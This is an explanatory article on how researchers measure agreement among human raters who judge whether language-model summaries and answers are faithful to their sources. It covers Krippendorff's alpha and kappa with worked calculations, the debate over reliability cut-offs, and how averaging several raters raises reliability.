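# Low agreement among human raters of faithfulness: what Krippendorff's alpha shows and what it means for evaluation

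## What raters are asked to judge and how alpha measures their agreement

A language model that summarizes a document, or answers a question from documents it has retrieved, can make statements that those documents don't support. Researchers call a generated text faithful if its source supports everything in it. Those who study systems that retrieve documents before answering usually call this property groundedness. To measure a system's faithfulness, researchers commonly hire people, known as raters or annotators, to read the source beside the output and judge whether the source supports it. They then use the averaged judgments to rank systems and as the standard for evaluating automatic judges.

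*Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies on summarization, reports persistently low agreement among raters of faithfulness, especially for summaries that reword their source heavily. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspaper articles, broadcasts and similar material. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The meaning of a low value depends on what the raters had to judge and how the formula turns their answers into a number.

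### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose a source reads, "A strike closed the Eiffel Tower to visitors on Monday. The tower reopened on Wednesday morning." A system might write any of the following.

- "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because of a strike." The source supports this.
- "The Eiffel Tower reopened on Tuesday." The source contradicts this.
- "The Eiffel Tower dates from 1889." This is true, but the source contains nothing about it.

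Only the sentence about the strike is faithful. The sentence about 1889 is unfaithful because the source doesn't support it, although any encyclopedia would confirm it. A faithful sentence can also be false. If the reporter got the day wrong and the strike began on Sunday, the sentence that says Monday is still faithful.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew this distinction for one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They call unsupported content hallucination. It is intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the article and extrinsic if it adds material the article lacks. One journalist's summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never mentions, so the correct date counted as an extrinsic hallucination. Correct additions like this were uncommon in the machine-written summaries. For the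 best of the four models, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but factually correct.

Maynez and colleagues nevertheless held that true additions are acceptable where they improve a summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on the point. A rater who passes the sentence about 1889 may therefore have a reasonable view of what makes a good summary but be answering a different question from the one on the form. Definitions also differ on omissions. Lamsiyah and colleagues rule them out along with additions, so a rater who followed their definition could fault a summary for leaving out the tower's reopening, while a rater who checks only whether the source supports the summary would not.

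Some studies try to close these gaps through the wording of the task. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) asked raters to put "according to the news article" in front of the sentence and decide whether the result is accurate. "According to the news article, the Eiffel Tower dates from 1889" is wrong if the article doesn't give that date, even if the rater knows the date is correct. The instructions in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) told raters to look for support in the document, not for general plausibility, and to mark down conversational embellishments. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), when the document does not directly support a sentence, raters also decide whether the document and outside knowledge together would verify it.

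Benchmarks for language models now score faithfulness and world knowledge separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports one accuracy score for long answers that must be based on a supplied document and another for factual questions that a model answers from memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% with documents and 63.2% from memory. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0% and 76.4%. The newer model recalled more facts but was somewhat less faithful to its documents, a difference that a single accuracy score would have hidden.

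### Choices that come before the first rating

Researchers have to choose the size of the item, the unit that receives one judgment. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge the whole output because two parts of an output may each be supported but mislead together, for instance when a summary puts events in the wrong order. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses smaller items. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) paired each sentence of an answer generated from retrieved documents with the first passage it cited. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 track also checks answers sentence by sentence.

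The choice of unit changes the result considerably. A ten-sentence answer with one error is unfaithful when judged as a whole, but nine of its sentences are faithful when judged separately. Sentences can also be split further, because each may contain several claims, any of which can be wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used a language model to split summary sentences from a dialogue dataset into separate claims and found an average of 4.7 per sentence.

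Studies use different rating scales. Rashkin and colleagues asked a yes/no question, which keeps the task simple but doesn't record degrees. TREC assessors in 2024 chose between full, partial and no support. The podcast study used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the content had some connection to the source but also included unsupported claims. A longer scale records more detail, but it also gives two raters who see the same flaw more ways to score it differently.

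Studies differ in who their raters are and how many they use. The podcast study recruited ten students. *FEQA* (2020) used crowd workers, who first decided whether a sentence made sense and then whether it was faithful. If it was unfaithful, they decided whether the offending content was absent from the source or contradicted it. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters and collected five judgments per item.

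Finally, researchers need a rule for merging several judgments into one score. Suppose three raters give a summary 5, 5 and 4 out of 5. The mean is 4.67. If "faithful" requires a 5 from most raters, the summary passes, but if it requires a 5 from all of them, it fails. Zhang and colleagues report that the AggreFact benchmark, which pools older rating studies, uses different rules for different datasets. A summary from its SummEval data counts as consistent only if every rater gave it a 5, whereas a summary from its FRANK data needs only a majority of raters who found no factual error. Maynez and colleagues were more lenient than the SummEval rule and counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three raters had marked at least one word. The label "faithful" is therefore stricter in some datasets than in others, even if the raters behaved identically.

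### Reliability and validity

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, equate the reliability of ratings with their reproducibility, meaning that different raters who apply the same instructions to the same items should produce the same data, within a tolerable margin of error. Agreement is evidence of reproducibility only if the raters work independently, the items are at least close to a random sample of the material in question, and a researcher could find similar raters elsewhere.

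Raters can easily lose their independence if they see another label before choosing their own. At TREC 2024, human assessors who judged from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for 56% of the sentence–passage pairs. On other topics, where assessors saw the model's label first, the labels matched for 72% of pairs. The topics were not the same, but some of the difference presumably came from seeing the model's label.

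Ratings are valid, as distinct from reliable, if they measure what they are meant to measure, which here is whether the source really supports a statement. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey for computational linguists, treat reliability as a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. If raters contradict each other about an item, they cannot all be right. But raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as when a whole team marks the sentence about 1889 as supported.

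In *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, Krippendorff explains that studies report agreement instead of accuracy because measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard to compare the ratings against. Such standards rarely exist, and where one does, there is little need for the ratings. Evidence of reproducibility is weaker than evidence of accuracy, but researchers can usually get it.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of a gap between reliability and validity in this field. Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it has support. The study had five language models judge single sentences and selected those that all five flagged in summaries labeled "faithful". A person then compared the flagged sentences with the source and found that 37 of 51 were unsupported in the three benchmarks whose labels derive from human ratings. Because the study selected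 suspicious cases, these counts do not give the overall error rate, but they do show that labels can depart from the definition they are supposed to follow. If raters share the habit of forgiving one unsupported sentence in an otherwise sound summary, no agreement statistic will reveal it.

### Scores for items and scores for systems

An item-level faithfulness score is the score for one output, which a developer might use to decide whether to block that answer. A system-level score is the average over many outputs from one system, and is usually used to rank systems.

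TREC 2024 converts support labels into scores by giving 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one sentence with no citation, the average over the two cited sentences is 0.75, which Thakur and colleagues call weighted precision. The average over all three sentences is 0.5, which they call weighted recall. A system's score on each measure is the average over its answers.

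Researchers can compare two sets of scores, such as those from people and from an automatic metric, at the level of single summaries or of whole systems. At the summary level, they take one document, correlate the two sets of scores across the systems that summarized it, repeat this for every document and average the correlations. At the system level, they first average each system's scores under each method, then compute one correlation across systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) gives the formulas, and *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) defines both levels the same way.

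Two raters can disagree on many single items and still rank systems similarly. At TREC 2024, people and GPT-4o chose the same label for only 56% of the pairs judged from scratch, yet their rankings of the submitted systems had a Kendall correlation above 0.79. A correlation of 0.79 means that the two rankings put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Both figures compare people with a model rather than with other people. Studies of faithfulness normally report alpha for single ratings of single items.

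### The formula

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters match. Below 100%, this share has no fixed meaning because the number of matches expected by chance depends on the scale. Two people who answer at random will match, on average, on half of yes/no items but only a fifth of items rated on a five-point scale. Hayes and Krippendorff reject percent agreement largely for this reason.

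Alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce. In Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, the general form is

alpha = 1 − Do/De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the expected disagreement. If raters never disagree, Do is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree as much as chance predicts, Do equals De and alpha is 0. Negative values occur when raters disagree more than chance predicts.

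Both quantities come from a coincidence matrix, a table that counts pairs of ratings within items. Write o(c,k) for the number of times the value c meets the value k in the same item, n(c) for the number of times raters used the value c, and n for the total number of ratings that have a partner. Write d(c,k) for the distance between two values. Then

Do = (1/n) × the sum of o(c,k) × d(c,k)²

De = 1/(n(n − 1)) × the sum of n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k)²

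with both sums running over all pairs of values. For yes/no labels the squared distance is simply 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

Suppose two raters judge ten sentences. Both choose "supported" for four sentences and "unsupported" for another four, and they disagree on the remaining two. The matrix counts every sentence twice, once as the pair (rater A, rater B) and once as (rater B, rater A), so it does not matter who gave which label. The four sentences with two "supported" labels add eight to the top left cell, and the two sentences the raters disagree on add two to each mismatch cell.

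| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Four of the 20 entries are mismatches, which gives Do = 4/20 = 0.20. For the expected disagreement, imagine all 20 labels on slips of paper in a hat. Draw one slip, then another without putting the first one back. Of the 19 slips that remain, ten carry the other label, so the chance of a mismatch is 10/19. The formula yields the same number:

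De = (10 × 10 + 10 × 10)/(20 × 19) = 200/380 = 0.526

alpha = 1 − 0.20/0.526 = 0.62

Raw agreement is 80%, but chance alone would produce about 47%. Alpha measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters close. Here it is 0.62, just under the 0.667 that social scientists commonly require for even tentative conclusions.

De, the disagreement expected by chance, depends on how often raters use each label, so the same raw agreement can produce different alphas. Rashkin and colleagues found 89% agreement between pairs of raters on both news summaries and answers in conversations, but alpha was 0.69 for the summaries and 0.76 for the answers. By the formula, De must have been lower for the summaries, as it is when one label dominates.

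### Scales and missing ratings

Krippendorff's alpha uses a distance function to measure how far apart two ratings are, and researchers choose the function to suit the data. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, the function can treat a 5 and a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 5 and a 1.

The nominal distance counts every mismatch the same, which suits unordered labels such as types of error. The interval distance is the difference between the two ratings, which alpha squares, so a 5 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 5 against a 1 counts as 16. This assumes the steps of the scale are equally wide.

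The ordinal distance assumes only that the values have an order. It counts how many ratings lie between two values, including half of the ratings at each end:

d(c,k) = the sum of n(g) for all values g from c to k − (n(c) + n(k))/2

In one of Krippendorff's examples, raters used the value 1 nine times, 2 thirteen times, 3 ten times and 4 five times. The ordinal distance from 1 to 2 is 9 + 13 − 11 = 11, or 121 when squared. From 3 to 4 it is 10 + 5 − 7.5 = 7.5, or about 56 when squared. A disagreement between two frequently used neighboring values therefore counts more than one between two rarely used ones.

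How much the choice of distance affects alpha depends on the pattern of disagreement. Hayes and Krippendorff analyzed five people's ratings of 40 newspaper articles, on a four-point scale for how competitive a political candidate appeared. Alpha was 0.48 with the nominal distance and 0.76 with the ordinal one, because most disagreements were a single step apart. If a paper reports alpha for a graded scale without naming the distance, readers cannot tell which one was used.

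Raters also skip items, and large studies often split the work so that nobody rates every item. Alpha can be calculated without filling in the missing ratings. An item with m ratings has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds 1/(m − 1) to the matrix. If four people rate an item 2, 2, 3 and 2, there are six pairs of 2 with 2, three of 2 with 3 and three of 3 with 2. Divided by three, they add 2, 1 and 1 to the matrix, for a total of four, one for each rating. An item with only one rating has no pairs, so it is left out. Krippendorff works through an example with four raters and twelve items, in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only rating for its item, so the calculation uses 40.

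Alpha calculated from a sample of ratings is uncertain. Researchers usually estimate that uncertainty with the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many new samples from the existing ratings and recalculates alpha for each. The resulting intervals can be wide. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of a search tool for scientific papers, had three raters score 40 extracted statements for groundedness from 1 to 5. The raters gave identical scores to 67.5% of the statements, but ordinal alpha was 0.30, largely because low scores were rare. The 95% interval for alpha ran from 0.05 to 0.53, so the ratings are compatible with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to a moderate amount.

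### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Many papers report kappa instead of alpha. Kappa is also a chance-corrected measure, built from agreement in place of disagreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and calculates expected agreement from how often each rater uses each label. In the ten-sentence example, suppose each rater chose "supported" for one of the two sentences they disagree on. Each rater then uses each label five times, expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Now suppose rater A chose "supported" for both of those sentences. Rater A then has six "supported" labels and rater B has four, so expected agreement falls to 0.48. Kappa rises to 0.615 even though the disagreement is now systematic, with rater A more lenient than rater B. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's kappa for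 this reason. Alpha is 0.62 in both cases.

Fleiss' kappa works for several raters. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, which pools the labels of all raters before computing expected agreement. Fleiss' kappa for the ten sentences is 0.60. Alpha with the nominal distance differs from it only by a correction for small samples, the n − 1 in the formula for De, and the two converge as the number of ratings grows. The practical differences are that Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item and treats all mismatches alike. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an evaluation of a policy assistant for students, reports both statistics for 39 answers that three raters scored for groundedness from 0 to 2. The ordinal alpha was 0.894 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.848. With 117 ratings, the small-sample correction accounts for only about 0.001 of the difference, so nearly all of it comes from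 the ordinal distance.

For interval data, alpha is related to the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than between raters of the same item. With squared differences as distances, Do in the formula for alpha is twice the average variance of the ratings within an item and De is twice the variance of all ratings together, so the factor of two cancels. Hayes and Krippendorff state that for two raters, interval alpha equals Pearson's version of the intraclass correlation. An interval alpha of 0.60 can therefore be read as meaning that 40% of the variation in the scores comes from differences among people rating the same text.

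## The view that ratings with low alpha should not be used

Krippendorff argues that researchers should not draw conclusions from ratings with low alpha. They collect faithfulness labels as evidence for a conclusion, such as that one system produces fewer unsupported statements than another. He reasons that if other equally qualified raters following the same instructions would have produced different labels, the conclusion depends on who did the rating.

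Hayes and Krippendorff say that a set of ratings might reflect either properties of the texts, on which other people could also agree, or quirks of the raters that nobody could reproduce. The more that independent raters agree, and the more items they rate, the safer it is to assume that another team's ratings would have served equally well.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, Krippendorff says that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analyzing. Other people then have trouble interpreting the findings or building on them. He adds that nobody can observe unreliability directly until it causes trouble, so researchers have to infer it in advance from disagreement. In faithfulness evaluation, the trouble may never become visible, because a benchmark with bad labels still produces a ranking.

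### The cut-offs and their conditions

Krippendorff's cut-offs come from his textbook *Content Analysis*. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarizes the 2019 edition's advice, which is to aim for an alpha of 1.000, treat data as reliable in most cases from 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and reject data below 0.667.

When raters use yes and no labels about equally often, expected disagreement is about 0.5. Two raters then differ on about one sentence in ten at the 0.800 cut-off and one in six at the 0.667 cut-off. Two people tossing coins would have an alpha near 0, so ATLAS.ti's comparison of an alpha of 0.500 to tossing a coin is misleading. Even so, at 0.500 a second rater would reverse about one label in four.

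*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 threshold to a remark about practice in content analysis in the 1980 edition of Krippendorff's book. Researchers in that field often looked for correlations between two hand-coded variables, and Krippendorff observed that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. This practical observation makes sense, since random errors in either variable weaken the correlation, but it does not show that 0.8 is the right level for other uses.

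The lower threshold was even less of a rule at first. Artstein and Poesio call Krippendorff's 1980 description of the 0.67 boundary "highly tentative and cautious". By 2004, they report, he regarded 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose and called even that "a pretty low standard". They also cite Kimberly Neuendorf's 2002 textbook, which reviewed several proposals and concluded that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 in most situations, with wide disagreement about lower values.

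The cut-offs apply only if the raters work independently. Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high if the raters are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result, receive thorough but undocumented training, or settle their doubts by consensus. Artstein and Poesio summarize his requirements as three or more raters, clear criteria for choosing them, and instructions fixed in advance. They point out that computational linguists often break these rules by adding instructions as new problems come up and by using long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research. An alpha of 0.85 from such a team may be weak evidence of how well strangers would agree using the same guidelines.

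Sampling error also matters. In the newspaper example, where ordinal alpha was 0.76, Hayes and Krippendorff calculated a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Using the bootstrap, they estimated about a 1% probability that the true alpha is below 0.70 and a 95% probability that it is below 0.80. A researcher can therefore use these ratings with some confidence if the required minimum is 0.70, but should not use them if it is 0.80.

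Hayes and Krippendorff do not consider it enough to test whether agreement is better than chance, because raters can beat chance and still disagree far too often. The test doesn't measure how far they fall short of perfect agreement, which is the relevant question. In *GRAFT*, for instance, agreement was probably better than chance, but even the top of the interval for alpha, 0.53, is well below 0.667.

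Showing that alpha exceeds a cut-off also takes more items than many studies have. *GRAFT*, for example, had 40 statements. For two raters and four equally common categories, ATLAS.ti gives a minimum of 139 codings to establish an alpha of 0.800 at the 5% significance level, and 81 for 0.667. The required number rises if some categories are rare, as unfaithful sentences often are.

The right cut-off also depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. The ATLAS.ti guide recommends stricter criteria where a result could endanger someone's life. A hospital that uses ratings to approve a system for summarizing patient records should therefore require a higher alpha than a developer choosing between two drafts of a prompt. The guide gives no formula for setting alpha according to potential harm, so researchers have to justify the level they choose.

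### How the cut-offs reached computational linguistics

Computational linguists adopted the cut-offs through Jean Carletta's paper *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996). Researchers at the time had no common way to show that their labels were reliable. Some reported the percentage of matches between pairs of raters, and others argued informally that experienced and less experienced raters agreed about equally well. Carletta objected that nobody could interpret such figures without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance, and proposed that the field use kappa, as content analysts did.

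Carletta recommended kappa and passed on the content analysts' rule of thumb with it, including the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.67. Krippendorff had written about alpha, but applying the rule to kappa did little harm because the two measures are nearly equivalent for unordered categories. The caution attached to the lower cut-off was more easily forgotten. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, an early study of phrases such as "the tower", cites Carletta for the rule but gives the lower cut-off as 0.68.

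Annotators have reached the standard on some tasks, such as labeling whether a speaker in a dialogue is asking a question, making a statement or doing something else. Among the schemes for this task that Artstein and Poesio list, agreement was 0.83 for one with 13 labels, 0.80 for one with 42 and 0.90 for one with 20. Even so, they concluded that after a decade of experience it was still not settled which values were acceptable, and they called the decision "little more than a black art".

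Agreement on faithfulness is lower. Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters reached alphas of 0.69 and 0.76, which are high enough only for tentative conclusions. Anyone who required an alpha of at least 0.800 would have to set aside this carefully run study and much of the other human evidence about faithfulness.

Whether alpha is high enough for the ratings to be used can also depend on the distance function. For the newspaper ratings, alpha is high enough for tentative conclusions with the ordinal distance, but too low for any conclusions with the nominal distance.

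### Landis and Koch's bands and the loose use of words

Many papers describe agreement in words instead of comparing it with Krippendorff's cut-offs. The biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known vocabulary in 1977, for kappa. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and 0.81 to 1.00 almost perfect. These bands are still in use, for example in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), which applies them to Cohen's kappa between a language model and expert reviewers of child welfare records.

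Landis and Koch introduced the bands for one worked example and described them as "clearly arbitrary", as a research note from The AGI Company points out. They did not derive the bands from the consequences of error. The bands are also much more lenient than Krippendorff's rule. Krippendorff would reject data with an alpha of 0.62, a value that Landis and Koch's bands label as substantial agreement.

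Other authors have proposed different labels for the same values. *Topic Modeling, Clade-assisted Sentiment Analysis, and Vaccine Brand Reputation Analysis* (2021), which examines Facebook comments about COVID-19 vaccines, uses a scale published by Mary McHugh in 2012. On that scale, a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 is "weak", whereas Landis and Koch would call it "moderate".

Because kappa is so common, researchers often use its labels to describe alpha, though not always accurately. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) had three raters score summaries of product reviews for faithfulness and six other qualities. They called the average alpha of 0.50 moderate and, like Landis and Koch, used "substantial" for values from 0.61 to 0.80. A follow-up study from the same university and company, *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*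 (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025), reported an average alpha of 0.70. That value is substantial on the earlier paper's scale, but the follow-up used "moderate" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "substantial" only for values from 0.81.

In *MedTutor*, Jang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that writes teaching material for radiologists in training. Two radiologists rated its output from 1 to 5. Before calculating alpha, the researchers merged ratings of 1 and 2 into one category and 4 and 5 into another, so a 4 from one radiologist and a 5 from the other no longer counted as a disagreement. They called the resulting alpha "good" for textbook summaries (0.661) and "fair" for the relevance of retrieved papers (0.493). Hayes and Krippendorff, by contrast, called their own alpha of 0.76 "modest".

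| Ratings | Alpha | Authors' word | Landis and Koch's word | Krippendorff's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, paper relevance | 0.493 | fair | moderate | do not accept |
| Siledar and colleagues, average of seven qualities | 0.50 | moderate | moderate | do not accept |
| Jang and colleagues, textbook summaries | 0.661 | good | substantial | do not accept |
| Attri and colleagues, average of seven qualities | 0.70 | moderate | substantial | tentative conclusions |
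| Hayes and Krippendorff, newspaper articles | 0.76 | modest | substantial | tentative conclusions |

The averages in the table also hide differences between the qualities. For faithfulness alone, alpha was 0.63 in the study by Siledar and colleagues and 0.79 in the study by Attri and colleagues. Krippendorff's rule would exclude the first set of ratings and allow tentative conclusions from the second. Both teams later raised alpha by having raters discuss their larger disagreements. Ratings made after such discussion are no longer independent, so the higher alphas don't show that new raters would agree.

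A word like "good" or "moderate" is of little use to a reader unless the paper also reports alpha, its confidence interval and the distance function. Krippendorff's cut-offs at least specify what the researcher may do with the data.

### A simulation in which the cut-offs fail

Twelve years after Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics, she and Dennis Reidsma argued that no fixed cut-off is safe. They noted that computational linguists use ratings differently from content analysts in the 1970s, mostly training programs on hand-coded labels and then testing those programs on more labels of the same kind. Disagreement affects this process differently from content analysis, and the effect depends on the form of the disagreement.

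Nobody can measure the effect properly with real data, because the correct labels are unknown, so Reidsma and Carletta simulated a task in which they knew them. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a correct label. The feature and the label could each take five values, and the five labels were about equally common. They varied how strongly the feature predicted the label, in eight steps from weakly to very strongly.

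They then altered some of the correct labels to imitate a rater's mistakes, and trained a neural network to predict labels from 2,000 of the altered items. They scored the network on the remaining 1,000, once against the altered labels and once against the correct ones. In a real project, only the score against the altered labels would be available. They measured agreement by calculating Cohen's kappa between two simulated raters, who made equally many mistakes, on fresh items. They made 200 versions of the altered data, covering kappa values from 0 to 1.

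When the mistakes in the labels were random, the network's true accuracy was higher than its accuracy against the altered labels, because wrong test labels made some of its correct predictions count as errors. Random mistakes contain no pattern to learn, so the network could disregard them even at very low kappa.

The result changed when the simulated raters overused the least common label. The network learned to overuse it too, and its visible score was too high because it matched the altered labels partly by repeating the raters' mistakes. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, this inflation began once kappa fell below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, it occurred at kappa values that researchers commonly accept, and with a weak one it could occur even when kappa was above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta found much the same pattern when they used alpha instead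 of kappa or changed the size of the dataset.

This could happen with faithfulness. Suppose a source supports half of the sentences in a dataset, and each of two raters mislabels a random 10% of them. The raters match on 82% of sentences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so alpha is about 0.64, and a researcher who follows Krippendorff's rule would reject the ratings. Yet an automatic judge that was always right would still match 90% of either rater's labels.

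Now suppose the raters make no random mistakes, but 10% of the sentences are true statements that the source doesn't contain, such as the date the Eiffel Tower was built. Rater A wrongly accepts all of these as faithful, and rater B accepts half. The two disagree on only 5% of sentences, and alpha is about 0.90. An automatic judge trained on rater A's labels could learn to accept true but unsupported statements, in which case it would match rater A perfectly and be wrong about 10% of sentences.

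### Krippendorff's likely reply

Krippendorff could accept the finding about patterned mistakes without giving up his rule. As Reidsma and Carletta acknowledge, his 1980 argument already assumed random errors, and he advised analysts to look for structure in their disagreements. He suggested calculating reliability for each category and checking whether one rater stands apart from the rest. Reidsma and Carletta also quote advice from Krippendorff's *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) to test the "distinctions that matter" and to run experiments, of which their simulation is one, on how unreliable data affect the conclusions. On this reading, an alpha above 0.800 is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the data.

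The finding about random mistakes is harder for him to answer, because it suggests that some data with an alpha below 0.667 are usable. His best reply is that a researcher may not know whether the mistakes are random. They were random by design in the simulation, but a team with an alpha of 0.4 on real summaries has only the ratings, and the same alpha could come from carelessness, a lenient rater or two readings of the instructions.

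Reidsma and Carletta propose a partial check, which is to take only the items on which two raters disagree and test whether one rater's label helps to predict the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern. The check doesn't work for yes/no labels, because whenever two raters disagree, each label is the opposite of the other. For such labels, counting how often each rater was the lenient one is more useful. In the example with random mistakes, each rater would be the lenient one in about half of the disagreements, whereas in the Eiffel Tower example it would be rater A every time. But this count misses a bias that both raters share to the same degree, which is the kind that Reidsma and Carletta simulated.

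Reidsma and Carletta showed that agreement is a poor guide to whether a program can learn from a set of labels. Artstein and Poesio give another reply on Krippendorff's behalf, which is that reliability studies test whether the labels capture something observable. A program might learn to reproduce labels very well even if no one can say what they mean, and a reasonable level of agreement is the minimum evidence that they mean something.

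This reply is convincing about the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to use ratings with a low alpha should have to show why the disagreement is harmless for their purpose. But that requirement is weaker than a rule that excludes such ratings for every purpose, and the simulation is evidence against such a rule.

### What a cut-off can decide

The cut-offs are most useful when people rely on one rater's label for each item. According to Artstein and Poesio, this is the usual situation in computational linguistics. Several raters label a small sample, researchers calculate agreement on it, and then one rater labels each remaining item. Anyone who later uses the dataset depends on that rater's judgment. Alpha on the sample indicates how often a different rater would have chosen another label.

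A developer who blocks an answer because one rater called it unfaithful is relying on a single label, as is a researcher who uses one rater's labels to decide whether an automatic judge was right about a particular summary. With balanced yes/no labels and an alpha of 0.30, a second rater would disagree with about 35% of the labels. Treating any one of them as settled would be unreasonable, and Krippendorff's rule correctly forbids it. At an alpha of 0.85, a second rater would disagree with only 7 or 8%, although the raters may still share a mistake.

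Many evaluations average several raters' scores for each text, or the scores of hundreds of texts from each system, instead of relying on single labels. The average can be more reliable than the individual ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff themselves accept that a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is appropriate for measuring the reliability of a mean judgment.

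## The view that averages can be reliable when single ratings are not

Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that studies which keep only the mean of several ratings should report the reliability of that mean rather than the agreement between individual raters. Later researchers who use only the mean need to know how reliable it is.

Robert Ebel wrote in *Psychometrika* in 1951 that people who base decisions on average ratings should be concerned with the reliability of the averages. Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers in language processing began averaging ratings to compensate for unreliable crowd workers but kept measuring the reliability of individual ratings. A dataset can then look unusable even though a second team of raters would produce nearly the same average scores.

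Wong and Paritosh define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two repetitions of an aggregate rating. To measure it, a researcher recruits k raters, averages their ratings of each item, then does the same with k new raters and calculates alpha between the two sets of averages. When k is 1, this is ordinary agreement between raters.

Wong and Paritosh tried this on WordSim-353, a dataset of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10, and researchers who test language systems on the dataset use only the mean of the 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Alpha between the two sets was 0.574 when they took one rating per pair from each set, and 0.940 when they took the mean of all 13. The single ratings would fail Krippendorff's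 rule and the means would meet it, although both come from the same data.

This argument suits word similarity because two words are about as similar as people in general find them, so it makes sense to measure the average opinion. But whether a source supports a sentence depends on what the source says, and a large group of raters can be wrong about that.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Researchers can also estimate the reliability of a mean without repeating the study. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula for this in 1910. It follows from a simple model of what a rating consists of, which Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, also uses to explain alpha:

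rating = overall mean + true difference of the item + error

The true difference is the same for everyone who rates the item, while the error is new for every rating. Call the variance of the true differences T and the variance of the errors E. The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences:

r = T/(T + E)

Now average k ratings of the same item. The true difference stays as it was, because every rating contains it. The errors partly cancel, since some are too high and others too low, and the variance of the average of k independent errors is E/k. The reliability of the mean is therefore

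R(k) = T/(T + E/k) = kT/(kT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by T + E turns T into r and E into 1 − r, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R(k) = kr/(kr + 1 − r) = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose T is 3 and E is 7, so a single rating's reliability is 0.30. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the error variance to 7/3, so the reliability of the mean is 3/(3 + 2.33) = 0.56. With five raters it is 0.68, and with ten it is 0.81. If researchers can pay for ten raters, they can thus get means that pass Krippendorff's higher cut-off from ratings that individually fall far short of the lower one.

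| Reliability of one rating | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 | Ratings needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 2 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for k. For a target of 0.80, k is 4(1 − r)/r, rounded up. The number of raters needed rises steeply as r approaches zero. If r is exactly zero, no number of raters will help, because the ratings contain no true variance.

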